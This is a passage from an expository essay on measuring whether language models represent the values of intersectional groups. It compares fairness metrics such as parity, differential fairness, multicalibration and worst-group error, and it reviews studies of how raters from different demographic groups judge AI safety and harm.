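Researchers who study disagreement between human raters have two standard replacements for the true label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition that used both. In one task, a system predicts the distribution of the raters' judgments, for example on whether a social media exchange is ironic. In the other, it predicts each rater's label, so each rater's answer counts as correct for that rater.

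A system can do better on one of the two replacements and worse on the other. Suppose 70 percent of a group says yes to a question, and nothing distinguishes them from those who say no. A system that predicts yes for everyone is right about 70 percent of the people but gets the distribution badly wrong. A system that predicts yes for a random 70 percent reproduces the distribution but is right about only 58 percent of the people (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that such changes can make the fit to the distribution worse. An auditor has to choose between the replacements based on what the system is for.

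### One disagreement, three systems

A yes-or-no question on which two cells of equal size disagree can show what happens to each metric. In cell A, 90 percent of people say yes, and in cell B, 10 percent do. One system says yes to everyone. Another says yes to a random half of the people in each cell. A third is tailored to the cells and says yes to a random 90 percent of people in cell A and a random 10 percent in cell B.

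| | Yes to everyone | Yes to half | Tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (yes to people who would say no), A and B | 100%, 100% | 50%, 50% | 90%, 10% |
| Disagreement with people's own answers, A and B | 10%, 90% | 50%, 50% | 18%, 18% |
| Gap between the system's yes rates for A and B | 0 points | 0 points | 80 points |
| Differential fairness, ε | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Largest gap between the system's yes rate and a cell's own | 90 points | 40 points | 0 points |

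The system that answers yes to everyone contradicts the opinions of nine in ten people in cell B, yet it has equal false positive rates, equal outputs and a perfect ε. The tailored system reproduces both cells' opinions exactly but fails all three tests.

### Error rates

Equal false positive rates mean little here because a model's default answer doesn't depend on who is asking. If a model answers yes to everyone at the same rate, it answers yes at that rate to the people who would say no, whichever intersectional group they belong to. On any single question, a model with one default answer therefore automatically has equal false positive rates across groups.

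Equal rates of overall disagreement are no better as a target. If a model says yes to everyone at rate m, and a share p of some cell says yes, the model disagrees with a share

m + p(1 − 2m)

of that cell. When cells differ in p, this comes out the same for all of them only if m is one half. So among default answers, only a coin toss treats the disagreeing cells equally. (The tailored system also has equal disagreement, but only because the two cells are mirror images. If 40 percent of cell B said yes, a tailored system would disagree with 48 percent of cell B and still 18 percent of cell A.)

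Error rates remain useful when a system predicts people's own judgments, such as a moderation tool that estimates whether a particular user will find a comment offensive. The auditor can count the tool's mistakes in each cell, just as Buolamwini and Gebru did. But even the best possible tool will have different error rates across cells, because a group split 60 to 40 is harder to predict than one split 90 to 10. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues cite proofs that calibrated predictions generally cannot also have balanced errors when groups differ. An auditor who finds a higher error rate in one cell should check how divided its members are before attributing the errors to the tool.

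### Statistical parity

Statistical parity compares a system's outputs across groups without using a true label, so it can be computed even when there is no correct answer. A model that gives everyone the same answer passes automatically. The test matters only when the model can respond differently to different people, either because it has information about them or because someone has told it to answer as a member of a group. Even then, equal outputs are the wrong target if the groups really disagree.

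Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that this mistake is widespread in research on language models. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring differences between groups. To test whether models can tell when those differences matter, they wrote 16,000 questions. The right answer distinguishes between groups in half of them and treats groups alike in the rest. One question from the first half asks which groups a synagogue may limit its search to when hiring an executive director, and US law allows it to prefer Jewish candidates.

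The main score is the share of questions in the first half for which the model picks the right group. Guessing would score a third. A second score falls if the model also singles out groups in the other half. Two of the ten models, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B, scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on either new score. Telling three of the larger models to be unbiased usually lowered the main score. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might say, after this instruction, that neither sex was.

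These models were from 2024, and the cause of their errors is disputed. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that models can often recognize the relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut, because the questions require them to do two things at once. When the researchers had ten models identify the differences before deciding, performance rose significantly on four benchmarks. If the researchers are right, a low score points more to a habit that developers can correct than to missing knowledge.

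Parity is still the right test wherever a person's group should make no difference. A model should help older women with a tax form as readily as it helps anyone else, and give them equally accurate information. These standards for quality of service apply even when people disagree about the topic of the conversation.

### Differential fairness

Differential fairness takes the ratio of every two cells' chances of each outcome. The tailored system has an ε of 2.2 because it says yes nine times as often to cell A as to cell B, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2. As with parity, systems that answer everyone alike get the lowest possible score.

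Foulds and colleagues assume that systematic differences between groups come from structural oppression, so they require a fairness definition to correct those differences rather than build them into the system. That assumption is reasonable for exam results or loan repayments, but not for most differences in values. If Catholics and atheists disagree about prayer, their disagreement is not an injury that a model could repair by giving both groups the same answer.

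The metric can be rescued by comparing each cell with itself. For every answer y and every cell, an auditor could require that

e^−ε ≤ (model's rate of y for the cell) / (cell's own rate of y) ≤ e^ε

The tailored system now has an ε of zero, and the coin toss has 1.61, because it produces a yes for cell B five times as often as cell B's members answer yes. As with the original metric, a bound on every cell also covers every larger group, because a group's ratio always lies between the lowest and highest ratios of its cells.

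For the system that always says yes, the new ε is infinite, since the system never gives an answer that some people in each cell hold. OpinionQA's measure penalizes this much less. If 90 percent of a group says yes and the model always does, the model scores 0.9, even though it never gives the answer held by the other 10 percent. Santurkar and colleagues found a real case of this in an OpenAI model that typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one answer. The new ε's sensitivity also makes it unreliable when an answer is rare or a cell is small, because it is a ratio, like the original metric.

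The version of the metric that subtracts the data's ε from the system's also still applies. With survey answers as the data, it shows whether a model exaggerates the differences between groups. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another say yes, the survey's ε is 0.41. A model that says yes 90 percent of the time when it answers as the first group and 10 percent as the second has an ε of 2.2, so the excess is 1.79. Kambhatla and colleagues suspect that models exaggerate these differences. But an excess of zero is not evidence that a model matches the survey, because a model that swapped the two groups' answers would have the same result.

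### Multicalibration

Multicalibration adapts most easily to questions of value, because it compares predicted probabilities with observed outcomes, and a person's own answer can serve as the outcome. If a model predicts a 30 percent chance that a rater will call a conversation unsafe, the auditor can check whether about 30 percent of women and about 30 percent of raters in India do so.

Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, built a system like this. One of their datasets, DICES-990, contains 990 chatbot conversations, each rated safe, unsafe or unsure by 60 people. A ready-made text encoder turns each conversation into a list of numbers, and the system learns a list of the same length for each of 14 groups of raters. To predict a person's rating, it averages the lists for that person's groups and adds the result to the conversation's list. During training, the system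 is penalized if its average prediction for a group differs from the group's ratings.

To test calibration, Parappan and Henao plotted predicted against actual frequencies for each group and fitted a line, which ideally has a slope of 1. The full system's average slope was 1.02. The average was 0.82 without the penalty and 0.74 for a system trained only on each conversation's majority rating, so both of those systems were overconfident. The full system also predicted ratings most accurately.

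However, each of the 14 groups in this test is defined by a single attribute, such as "woman", "Black" or "Gen Z". A Black woman enters the system as the average of her separate groups. The system might still learn that Black women rate some conversations differently from other women and other Black people, but the penalty doesn't require this and the test doesn't measure it. Adding intersectional cells to the list of groups would fix this in principle, but there would be fewer ratings per group.

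A model's estimates of survey answers can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for some groups. Kambhatla and colleagues trained a single correction for all groups that turns a model's stated percentages into estimates closer to survey results. It improved the average match in about 95 percent of their settings. In the science and health survey, the average score of five models rose from 70 to 81 percent for Central Africa but fell from 86 to 83 percent for Australia and New Zealand. Multicalibration is designed to prevent this pattern, in which the average improves while some groups get worse. Few of the differences for single groups were statistically significant, however, because each was based on only four to six test examples.

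The groups don't have to be demographic. In other tests, Parappan and Henao grouped judgments by the reasons people gave for them. For example, care was a reason to wake a boyfriend who sleeps too long, and autonomy was a reason not to. This avoids assuming that people who share a religion or a sex think alike. But their system needs a person's reasons before it can predict the judgment, and in practice people rarely give reasons first. Like the sunny days in Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' rainy city, these groups usually can't be identified in advance.

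Multicalibration does not determine which reply a model should give. A model might predict perfectly that 90 percent of cell A and 10 percent of cell B would say yes to a question, but it would still have to choose how to answer someone who asks that question without saying who they are.

### Worst-group error

An auditor can also adapt worst-group error, the largest error rate among the groups examined, by replacing each group's error rate with the distance between the model's answers and that group's answers. Two results limit what this measure can show.

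The first concerns what happens when an auditor splits groups into cells. Let a group consist of cells with shares w₁, w₂ and so on, which add up to 1. In cell c a share p_c of people say yes, and the model says yes to them at rate m_c. The cell's signed error is m_c − p_c, which is positive if the model says yes too often. The group's signed error is then

(w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …) − (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …) = w₁(m₁ − p₁) + w₂(m₂ − p₂) + …

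A group's error is the weighted average of its cells' errors. An average can't be further from zero than the most extreme value in it, so at least one cell has an error at least as large as the group's. Splitting groups into cells can therefore raise the worst-group error but never lower it.

Suppose a model says yes 60 percent of the time, and so do women as a whole. If half of the women are in a cell where 80 percent say yes and half are in a cell where 40 percent do, measuring each cell separately raises the worst error from zero to 20 points, although the model hasn't changed. The same holds for OpinionQA's distance on questions with several ordered options, because a group's running totals across the options are averages of its cells' running totals.

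An audit will almost always find a higher worst-group error among cells than among single-attribute groups, so that finding alone proves nothing. Sampling error makes the difference larger. Suppose exactly half of every cell would say yes and a model says yes half the time, so it is right about every cell. If an auditor surveys 1,000 people, the worst error will average about 2.5 points with two groups of 500 and about 27 points with 50 cells of 20. All of this error comes from sampling.

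A fair comparison is with random groups of the same size. If sorting people by birth month produces as large an error as sorting them by race and sex, the audit has found nothing about race and sex. Parappan and Henao ran a similar check on DICES-990. A version of their system without the penalty scored 0.74 for telling ratings apart, where 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.68 when they assigned the ratings to random groups, so some of the system's performance came from who the raters were.

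(The rule that splitting never lowers the error has an exception. With persona prompting, the auditor might tell the model to answer as a woman in one test and as a Muslim woman in another. The model's answers as a woman need not be an average of its answers as women of each religion, so the more specific prompts can produce smaller errors.)

The second result is that a single default answer must miss at least one of two groups by at least half the distance between them. In the example above, 90 percent of cell A and 10 percent of cell B say yes. If a model answers yes at the same rate m for everyone, it misses cell A by |m − 0.9| and cell B by |m − 0.1|. These two distances add up to at least 0.8, so the larger is at least 0.4, or 40 percentage points. Santurkar and colleagues likewise note that no model can match every group perfectly by default.

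A face classifier can be right about everyone, because each photograph has its own correct answer and the classifier can give a different answer for each one. The companies in *Gender Shades* greatly improved their results for darker-skinned women with almost no loss of accuracy for anyone else. But when people in two cells ask a model the same question about values, an answer that better matches one cell's views may be a worse match for the other's.

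Suppose that cell A makes up 95 percent of the population and has a yes rate of 90 percent, while cell B makes up 5 percent and has a yes rate of 10 percent. The population's yes rate is then 86 percent. A model that matches it misses cell A by 4 points and cell B by 76. A developer who wants the smallest worst-group error will choose a yes rate of 50 percent, which misses both cells by 40. This lowers the error by 36 points for one person in twenty and raises it by 36 points for the other nineteen, whose error becomes ten times as large. Nobody should choose between these answers by metric alone, because choosing a metric already involves a judgment about how much weight a small group deserves.

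A fixed minimum standard is subject to the same limit. Himmelreich and colleagues consider requiring 70 percent accuracy for every group. If an auditor instead required a representativeness of 0.7, no default answer to this question could pass, because at least one cell would score 0.6 or lower. Comparing a model with the best result any single answer could achieve makes more sense. The model that matches the population has a worst error of 76 points, while the best single answer has a worst error of 40. The developer's choice therefore accounts for 36 points, and disagreement between the cells accounts for the other 40. Only a model that gives the cells different answers can get below 40.

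### How answers go together

All of these comparisons treat each question separately, so they can miss how people's values are related. People's views on religion, for example, are often correlated with their views on family, and a model might get both about right on average without reproducing that correlation.

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested this with 193 questions from the World Values Survey, covering ten groups: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East. They compared two ways of making Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answer as each group. They either prompted it with a persona or used OpinionGPT, which adds a component for each group, trained separately on posts from Reddit forums such as AskAGerman. Each version answered every question 500 times.

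On single questions, OpinionGPT was closer to people's survey answers than persona prompting was, with an average distance of 0.198 versus 0.219 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpinionGPT improved on the plain model for all ten groups, and persona prompting did so for all but liberals. Persona prompting also made the answers too uniform. On 17 questions, the model prompted as a liberal gave the same answer all 500 times.

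Williams and colleagues then looked at how answers go together:

1. Calculate each group's average answer to every question that has ordered options, which leaves 175 questions.
2. For each pair of questions, calculate the correlation between the averages across the ten groups. It is high if groups that favor one thing also tend to favor the other.
3. Do the same with the model's answers.
4. Measure how well the model's correlations, more than 15,000 of them, agree with the survey's.

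Two random halves of the survey agreed almost perfectly, at 0.999, and shuffled data scored about zero. On the same measure, OpinionGPT scored 0.09 and persona prompting scored 0.158. When Williams and colleagues grouped the questions into 12 topics, persona prompting rose to 0.24 and OpinionGPT fell to about zero. OpinionGPT was therefore worse at reproducing the pattern, even though it was better on single questions, and neither method reproduced the pattern well.

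These correlations depend only on the groups' average answers, so a model that matched every average exactly would also get the pattern right. But groups often differ by less than the model's errors, so a model can do reasonably well on every question and still get the pattern badly wrong. If 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of another agree with a statement, a model that puts them at 53 and 57 percent is off by only 7 points for each but has them in the wrong order, which is a serious failure in an audit of whose values a model reflects.

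The study has several limits. Each correlation is based on ten averages, the groups overlap, and the only base model tested was small. The order of the options also easily swayed that model's answers, so Williams and colleagues reversed it half the time. The study included no intersectional groups. Because the model answered each question separately, the test couldn't show which answers the same person would give. For example, if half of a group wants lower taxes and half of it wants more public spending, the share who want both could be anywhere from zero to half.

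*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) similarly argues that a model trained on isolated questions cannot learn which answers tend to occur together, so its method generates whole respondents. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) explains that when a model generates a respondent one answer at a time, the result can depend on which answer comes first, because the model's probabilities for each answer given the others may not fit any single population.

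Newer models seem to do better. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) tested language models as survey respondents, using an overall score that combines several measures, including answer distributions and relationships between variables. The models scored between 0.51 and 0.81, while the real answers of 100 people scored 0.89. The best model, MiniMax M3, did as well as a simple statistical model fitted to other respondents' answers. But the overall score could not separate the best models from human respondents, because some parts of it were so noisy with samples of 100 that two sets of real people matched each other only moderately. The measurement of answer distributions was more reliable, and on that measure no language model scored above 0.90, while a second sample of people scored 0.99.

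### Should a model match people's opinions?

Even a perfect score on all of these measures would not settle whether a model should match people's views. Wang and colleagues distinguish descriptive benchmarks, which test facts about the world, from normative ones, which test judgments about how things should be. A representativeness score is descriptive because it tests whether a model's answers match a fact, such as how many older women in Germany favor a policy. It becomes normative once a developer treats a higher score as an improvement.

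There is a decent case for matching a model's opinions to the public's. According to Santurkar and colleagues, any response to a subjective question carries an opinion, even a refusal, and a model's answers can influence what its users believe. If a model is bound to favor some opinions, the public's are easier to defend than those of its developers or of the few people who rated its responses. Anyone can check the match against a survey. A developer who aims to match groups also has to find out what they think, including groups not represented among the raters.

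Some requests clearly have a correct answer, which is an accurate description of what people think. This is true when a user asks what most Catholics in Brazil think about divorce, and when researchers try out a survey on a model and want the answers people would give, including the foolish ones.

The case for matching a group's views is much weaker when users want to know what is true or what they should do. Santurkar and colleagues note that a faithful match would reproduce racist views. If a fifth of a group believes that a safe vaccine is dangerous, a model that matched the group would give that answer one time in five. Matching also looks strange for a single user, who gets one answer rather than a distribution. If a group is split 60 to 40 on a moral dilemma, two of every five people who ask for advice would get the less popular answer by chance.

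Surveys are an imperfect guide to values. People may give the answer they think is respectable, and the wording of a question can change the result. Williams and colleagues add that the World Values Survey grew out of a European project and carries Western assumptions. Opinions also change, so a model that matched a survey five years ago may not match the same people now.

Kambhatla and colleagues warn that prompting and scoring a model by group risks reducing people to their demographics, because it treats the group as essential to its members' opinions. They see distributions as a partial answer, since a distribution at least shows that members disagree. Steering a model toward a group's views may also reinforce divisions and leave users in echo chambers.

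Intersectionality raises another objection. On a question about women's role in a religious community, a model that matches the whole community's answers gives men's opinions about as much weight as women's, though the women live with the consequences. Matching only the women's answers avoids this problem but may bring back the one that worried Foulds and colleagues. People who have long had little power may ask for little, and a model that repeats their modest demands could help keep them in that position. But a developer who overrides the women's answers on the assumption that they don't know their own interests doesn't treat them much better.

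I find no argument here that settles the matter for every use.

The objections count against matching as a general goal, but the case for it remains strong when someone wants a description of what people think. The argument that a model can't avoid taking sides shows only that developers need some standard. A model can also follow Overton pluralism and lay out the main positions and the reasons for them, instead of drawing one at random.

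A developer who decides against matching has to state another standard. Wang and colleagues do this openly in their normative benchmarks. One benchmark scores models on the premise that an assumption about someone is more harmful if it fits a stereotype than if it doesn't. People who reject that premise can dispute the benchmark or leave it out. Wang and colleagues advise against averaging the benchmarks because each is based on different values.

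Santurkar and colleagues likewise offer OpinionQA as a probe and warn developers not to optimize for it indiscriminately. When it is used as a probe, a low score for a cell is a reason to investigate. The developer may have considered the majority view in that cell and rejected it for reasons that its members could read and contest, or may never have asked the members for their views.

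## Do people at intersections judge AI differently from what their separate groups predict?

An auditor who wants to know what Muslim women value may not need to survey many of them. If the effects of religion and sex on people's answers add together, the auditor can estimate Muslim women's answers from those of Muslim men and of men and women of other religions. Otherwise, the auditor has to survey Muslim women directly.

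Most of the evidence on this question comes from people who rated AI outputs for safety or harm. Safety and harm are narrower topics than values in general, but the ratings still involve values because people differ over what counts as harmful.

### A hundred thousand safety ratings

In an early study, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues had 252 people rate 1,340 conversations with a chatbot, which produced about 101,000 ratings. The people talking to the chatbot had tried to provoke it into saying something unsafe. Raters answered 16 to 24 questions about the chatbot's last message, on topics such as harmful content, bias and misinformation, and a single "unsafe" answer made the whole rating unsafe.

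In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 people who rated this exchange, 61 called it unsafe, including 70 percent of the 23 Black raters and 36 percent of the 25 White raters.

Homan and colleagues collected the ratings in three phases. In the first two, raters in the United States and India judged the same 990 conversations. In the third, 104 raters in the United States, balanced by gender, race and age, judged 350 new conversations that contained more unsafe material.

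### How a multilevel model works

Each rater gave about 400 ratings, which makes a simple comparison of averages misleading. If a small group happens to include three unusually lenient people, their 1,200 ratings look like strong evidence about the whole group, although they reflect only three people's views. Homan and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a Bayesian multilevel model, a regression that estimates how strict each rater is as well as how groups of raters differ. It works roughly like this:

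1. Assume that each rating reflects a hidden score for how unsafe the conversation seemed to the rater. Two cutoffs divide these scores into safe, unsure and unsafe.
2. Treat the hidden score as a sum of terms for the conversation, the individual rater, the rater's race, gender, age and education, the phase of data collection, and chance.
3. Add interactions, which are extra terms for race combined with gender, age, education or phase.
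4. Assume that the raters' individual terms follow a bell curve, and estimate its width from the data. Do the same for the conversations. A rater with very few ratings then gets a term close to the average, because a few ratings are weak evidence that someone is unusually strict.
5. For the remaining terms, start with a prior, a rough description of which values are plausible, and update it on the ratings. If the model is right, each term's 95 percent credible interval has a 95 percent chance of containing the true value.

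In step 4, the model uses everyone's ratings to estimate how bad a conversation is, so it doesn't have to rely on a small group's ratings alone. It pools much less information for the interactions, because their priors were so wide that the estimate for a small cell depends almost entirely on the cell's own members. A multilevel model can also assume that the interactions follow a bell curve, which pulls the estimates for small cells toward what adding the separate group effects predicts, much as the method of Foulds and colleagues does.

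### South Asian and East Asian women

The clearest interactions between race and gender were for women from two Asian groups. The table shows the chance, calculated from the model's published coefficients, that a typical rater with a college degree would call an average conversation from the first phase unsafe. The additive prediction uses White men as the baseline.

| | Men | Women, if race and gender simply added | Women, with the interaction |
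|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9% | 13% | 13% |
| East Asian | 7% | 11% | 2% |
| South Asian | 13% | 19% | 34% |

White women were a little stricter than White men. Addition therefore predicts that East Asian women would be a little stricter than East Asian men, but they were more lenient. South Asian women were much stricter than addition predicts. (The paper says that East Asian women were 53.5 percent less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. That figure comes from the interaction alone, not from the gap between East Asian women and White men.)

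Both results are uncertain. On the scale of the hidden score, the interaction for East Asian women is −0.77, with a credible interval from −1.46 to −0.08, so it could be very small. For South Asian women it is 0.45, with an interval from −0.14 to 1.04, which includes zero. The model has seven interactions between race and gender. If none were real, there would still be a roughly 30 percent chance that at least one interval would exclude zero. The study also had only 24 East Asian raters, counting both men and women.

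In Homan and colleagues' model without interactions, South Asian raters were clearly stricter than White raters, and East Asian raters were clearly more lenient. This contradicts their conclusion that race affects ratings only in combination with other factors. Once the model includes interactions, the race term describes only raters in the baseline categories, such as men with a degree, so its small size is weak evidence about race in general.

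Country may also explain part of the South Asian result. The first two phases recruited raters in India, but the model has no term for where a rater lives, so it can't separate the effect of being South Asian from the effect of living in India.

Age had a strong effect of its own, with younger raters calling more conversations unsafe. (One sentence in the paper reverses the direction, but the graph, coefficients and discussion all match the direction given here.) The difference between young and old seemed smaller among East Asian and Black raters, although the intervals for both interactions include zero in the model that uses all the ratings. When Homan and colleagues fitted a model to the conversations whose severity experts had graded, the interaction for East Asian raters was clear and canceled most of the effect of age. But the raters are largely the same in both models, so the second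 result does not independently confirm the first.

The evidence on Indigenous raters is the thinnest, because there were only ten of them. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20 percent for benign conversations to 53 percent for extreme ones, a 33-point increase compared with 11 for White raters. Indigenous raters without a college education seemed especially strict, and the paper calls this effect "staggering". The estimated multiplier is 3.1, but its interval runs from 0.8 to 15.7. Each rater gave 400 ratings, but that doesn't make up for having so few people, and the model splits the ten further by education.

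### How much the interactions add

We can compare the variance explained by three versions of the model to see how much the interactions matter overall. The fixed effects are the terms for demographics and phase, and the total also includes the terms for individual raters and conversations.

| Model | Fixed effects | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Raters and conversations only | 0 | 0.588 |
| Demographics and phase added separately | 0.281 | 0.604 |
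| Interactions with race added | 0.297 | 0.604 |

Adding the interactions raised the figure for fixed effects by only 0.016 and left the total unchanged. Some of the 0.281 comes from the difference between phases, not from demographics. The interactions include race combined with phase, so even the 0.016 isn't all due to combinations of personal attributes.

The unchanged total is not strong evidence against intersectional effects, because the model already has a term for every rater. If South Asian women are stricter than the sum of the separate group effects predicts, a model without interactions can fit this by giving each of them a stricter individual term. Adding the interaction moves this strictness from the individual terms to the group term, so the total barely changes even if the interaction is real.

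The interactions also slightly improved the model's predictions of ratings left out of the fitting. But only one rating was left out at a time, so the model was still fitted to the same person's other ratings, and the improvement does not show that the patterns would hold for new raters. A better test would leave out all of a person's ratings at once.

### Later ratings of images and text

A study designed around intersections avoids some of these problems by recruiting enough people for each one. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) did this for AI-generated images. Its dataset, DIVE, sorts raters by two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups, which makes 30 intersections. The researchers recruited 23 to 25 people for each. After they removed careless raters, 637 remained, who had given about 32,000 ratings of 1,000 images and the prompts behind them. Each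 person rated about 50 images on a five-point scale for how harmful they found the image and how harmful others might find it.

The average differences were modest. The probability that a random woman rated harm to herself higher than a random man rated harm to himself was 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black and White raters and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest groups, a difference detectable only because the dataset is large. All three differences shrank when raters judged how harmful others would find the image.

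Rastogi and colleagues then tested whether people in the same group agree with one another more than with outsiders. Their measure of agreement is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. They divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with outsiders to get an index, which is above 1 when members agree more with one another.

| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
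|---|---|---|---|
| All Black raters | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| All Gen Z raters (18–27) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.04 |
| Black Gen Z raters | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 |
| Black millennials (28–43) | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.29 |
| East Asian Gen X raters (44 and over) | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.83 |

Young Black raters therefore agreed with each other more than you would expect from the figures for Black raters and for young raters. Of the 31 combinations, only young Black raters and Black millennials had results that were still significant after a correction for multiple tests. No combination of gender and age had a significant result even before the correction. Some combinations were less cohesive than either of their separate groups, so a narrower group doesn't always have a more distinctive view. The published agreement figures cover only pairs of attributes, although the design has three.

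DIVE is good evidence that people at some intersections share a recognizable view, but this analysis can't show whether that view differs from the sum of their separate groups' effects. If age and ethnicity each shift people's judgments independently, people who share both will usually resemble one another more than people who share only one, so a high index is not evidence that the two interact.

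To estimate the practical effect, Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else. They counted the images that the group would probably flag as unsafe and the others would pass. Of the 450 images that concerned bias, the count was 24 to 28 each for South Asian, Latinx and Black raters. These counts may overstate the differences, because each ethnic group gave only about six ratings per image. Repeated draws of five therefore mostly returned the same people's ratings and did little to rule out chance.

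In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The researchers collected the ratings to train models on different groups' preferences, but they also analyzed how the groups' ratings differed.

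They report that men had 18 percent lower odds than women of agreeing that a response was toxic. The gap in percentage points is smaller. If 30 percent of women agreed, about 26 percent of men would. Black participants had 44 percent higher odds than White participants of giving a better rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27 percent higher odds than liberals. Country made no significant difference to ratings of any of the five qualities.

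Ali and colleagues' regression includes no interaction terms, so it provides no evidence for or against intersectional effects. Testing for an interaction between, say, ethnicity and politics would also have been hard, since only 138 participants were Black and only 208 were conservative, and probably few were both.

### How much people differ within a group

People in the same group often disagree about whether a response is harmful. In DIVE, even the most cohesive group in the table had agreement of only 0.33. Ali and colleagues found similar agreement about toxicity, from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

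In Homan and colleagues' data, individual raters typically differ from what their demographics predict by about 0.81 on the scale of the hidden score, which is more than the 0.77 interaction for East Asian women. A typical South Asian woman has a 34 percent chance of calling an average first-phase conversation unsafe. For a South Asian woman who is 0.81 more lenient than that, the chance is 11 percent, close to a typical White man's, and for one who is 0.81 stricter, it is 65 percent.

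*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) measured how much raters' backgrounds explain their differences in strictness across eight safety datasets, including DIVE and the 990 conversations from the chatbot study. It first estimated how much raters differ, then added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to the model. These attributes improved the model's fit in six of the datasets but reduced the variance between raters by an average of only 5.25 percent. Cultural zones, which group countries by their answers to the World Values Survey, reduced it by 5.08 percent.

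These percentages describe only differences between raters, but ratings also vary because some content is worse. In Homan and colleagues' simplest model, differences between raters account for a little over a quarter of the total variance. In data like theirs, a 5 percent reduction in the variance between raters would amount to about 1.5 percent of the total variance.

In six datasets, cultural zones also explained differences that demographics did not. This supports the suspicion that country explains part of the apparent effect of being South Asian. An auditor who records race and gender but not where people live could mistake a cultural difference for an interaction.

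Combinations of traits seemed to matter more in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harm. Traits explained 2.3 percent of the variance on their own and 6.9 percent when interactions were included. The traits included moral values, empathy and experience of online abuse as well as demographics, so many of the interactions had little to do with race or gender. For example, political differences were larger in combination with experience of online toxicity.

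Chance could account for much of the threefold increase in variance explained. The model with interactions had 24 predictors for 100 people, and in an ordinary regression, 24 meaningless predictors would explain about a quarter of the variance in 100 people's average ratings. The model also had no term for individual raters, so it treated one person's 150 ratings as if they were independent. The finding needs a test on new raters before anyone relies on it.

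Demographics also do little to help software predict individuals' judgments. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) tested this on ratings of toxic comments by adding components for raters' demographic groups to a system that already modeled individual raters. The added components did not significantly improve its predictions. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a group's average explains how its members behave.

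According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, group identity influences judgments more on socially sensitive tasks than on tasks such as judging whether two words are similar. Even on political content, the links between group identity and judgments can be weak. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) measured them for posts about US elections, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The strongest link, between a rater's ideology and labeling a post as speculation, was 0.27, and most were much weaker.

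Some of the variation within groups is error rather than disagreement about values. A tired rater may misread a conversation or click the wrong button, and two people may interpret "harmful" differently. Researchers remove the most careless raters, but they would need to ask the same people about the same items twice to separate the remaining errors from real disagreement. Members of a group therefore probably differ less in their values than the low agreement figures suggest.

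### Why a weak predictor can still reveal a large gap

A group can differ substantially from others on average while most of the disagreement lies inside it. Suppose that 60 percent of cell A and 40 percent of cell B call a response unsafe, and that the cells are equal in size. A 20-point gap would be a major finding in most opinion surveys. But knowing which cell people belong to explains only 4 percent of the variance in their answers:

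variance between cells / total variance = 0.1² / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.04

Two random people disagree 48 percent of the time if they are from the same cell and 52 percent if they are from different cells. A system that guesses each person's answer from their cell is right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

The majority view in cell A doesn't reliably predict what one woman in it will say, because two in five of the women there don't share it. The 20-point difference still matters for measuring whose values a model reflects, because a majority vote would label the response unsafe in cell A and safe in cell B.

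Averages over many items can also hide disagreement about particular ones. *Who and What?* (2026) cites a study in which conservative raters found anti-Black statements less toxic than other raters did, but found text in African American English more toxic. In a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of text, conservatives might look as strict as other raters on average.

The same may be true of Black and White raters in the chatbot study. Their overall strictness did not clearly differ in the model without interactions, yet they were 34 points apart on the conversation about the lynching tree. Homan and colleagues chose that conversation as an illustration, so it probably isn't typical. But their published models assume that a rater's race has the same effect on every conversation within a phase, apart from differences in severity, so the models could not detect a group's objection to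 one particular kind of content.

Saakyan and colleagues looked at individual items. They estimate that raters who don't represent enough cultures would probably label about 10 percent of the items safe even though people from some cultural background consider them unsafe. That is a substantial number of mistakes, given how little of the variance between raters cultural background explains.

Variance explained can also hide disagreement in small cells because, like the weighted gap of Kearns and colleagues, it depends on a group's size. Suppose that a cell makes up 1 percent of raters, and that 90 percent of its members call a response unsafe, compared with 50 percent of everyone else. The gap is 40 points, but membership in the cell explains only about 0.6 percent of the variance. Demographics as a whole can therefore explain little of the variance even when a small cell disagrees sharply.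 To find such a disagreement, an auditor has to ask enough of the cell's members the specific questions on which they might differ.

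## How well do language models represent people at intersections?

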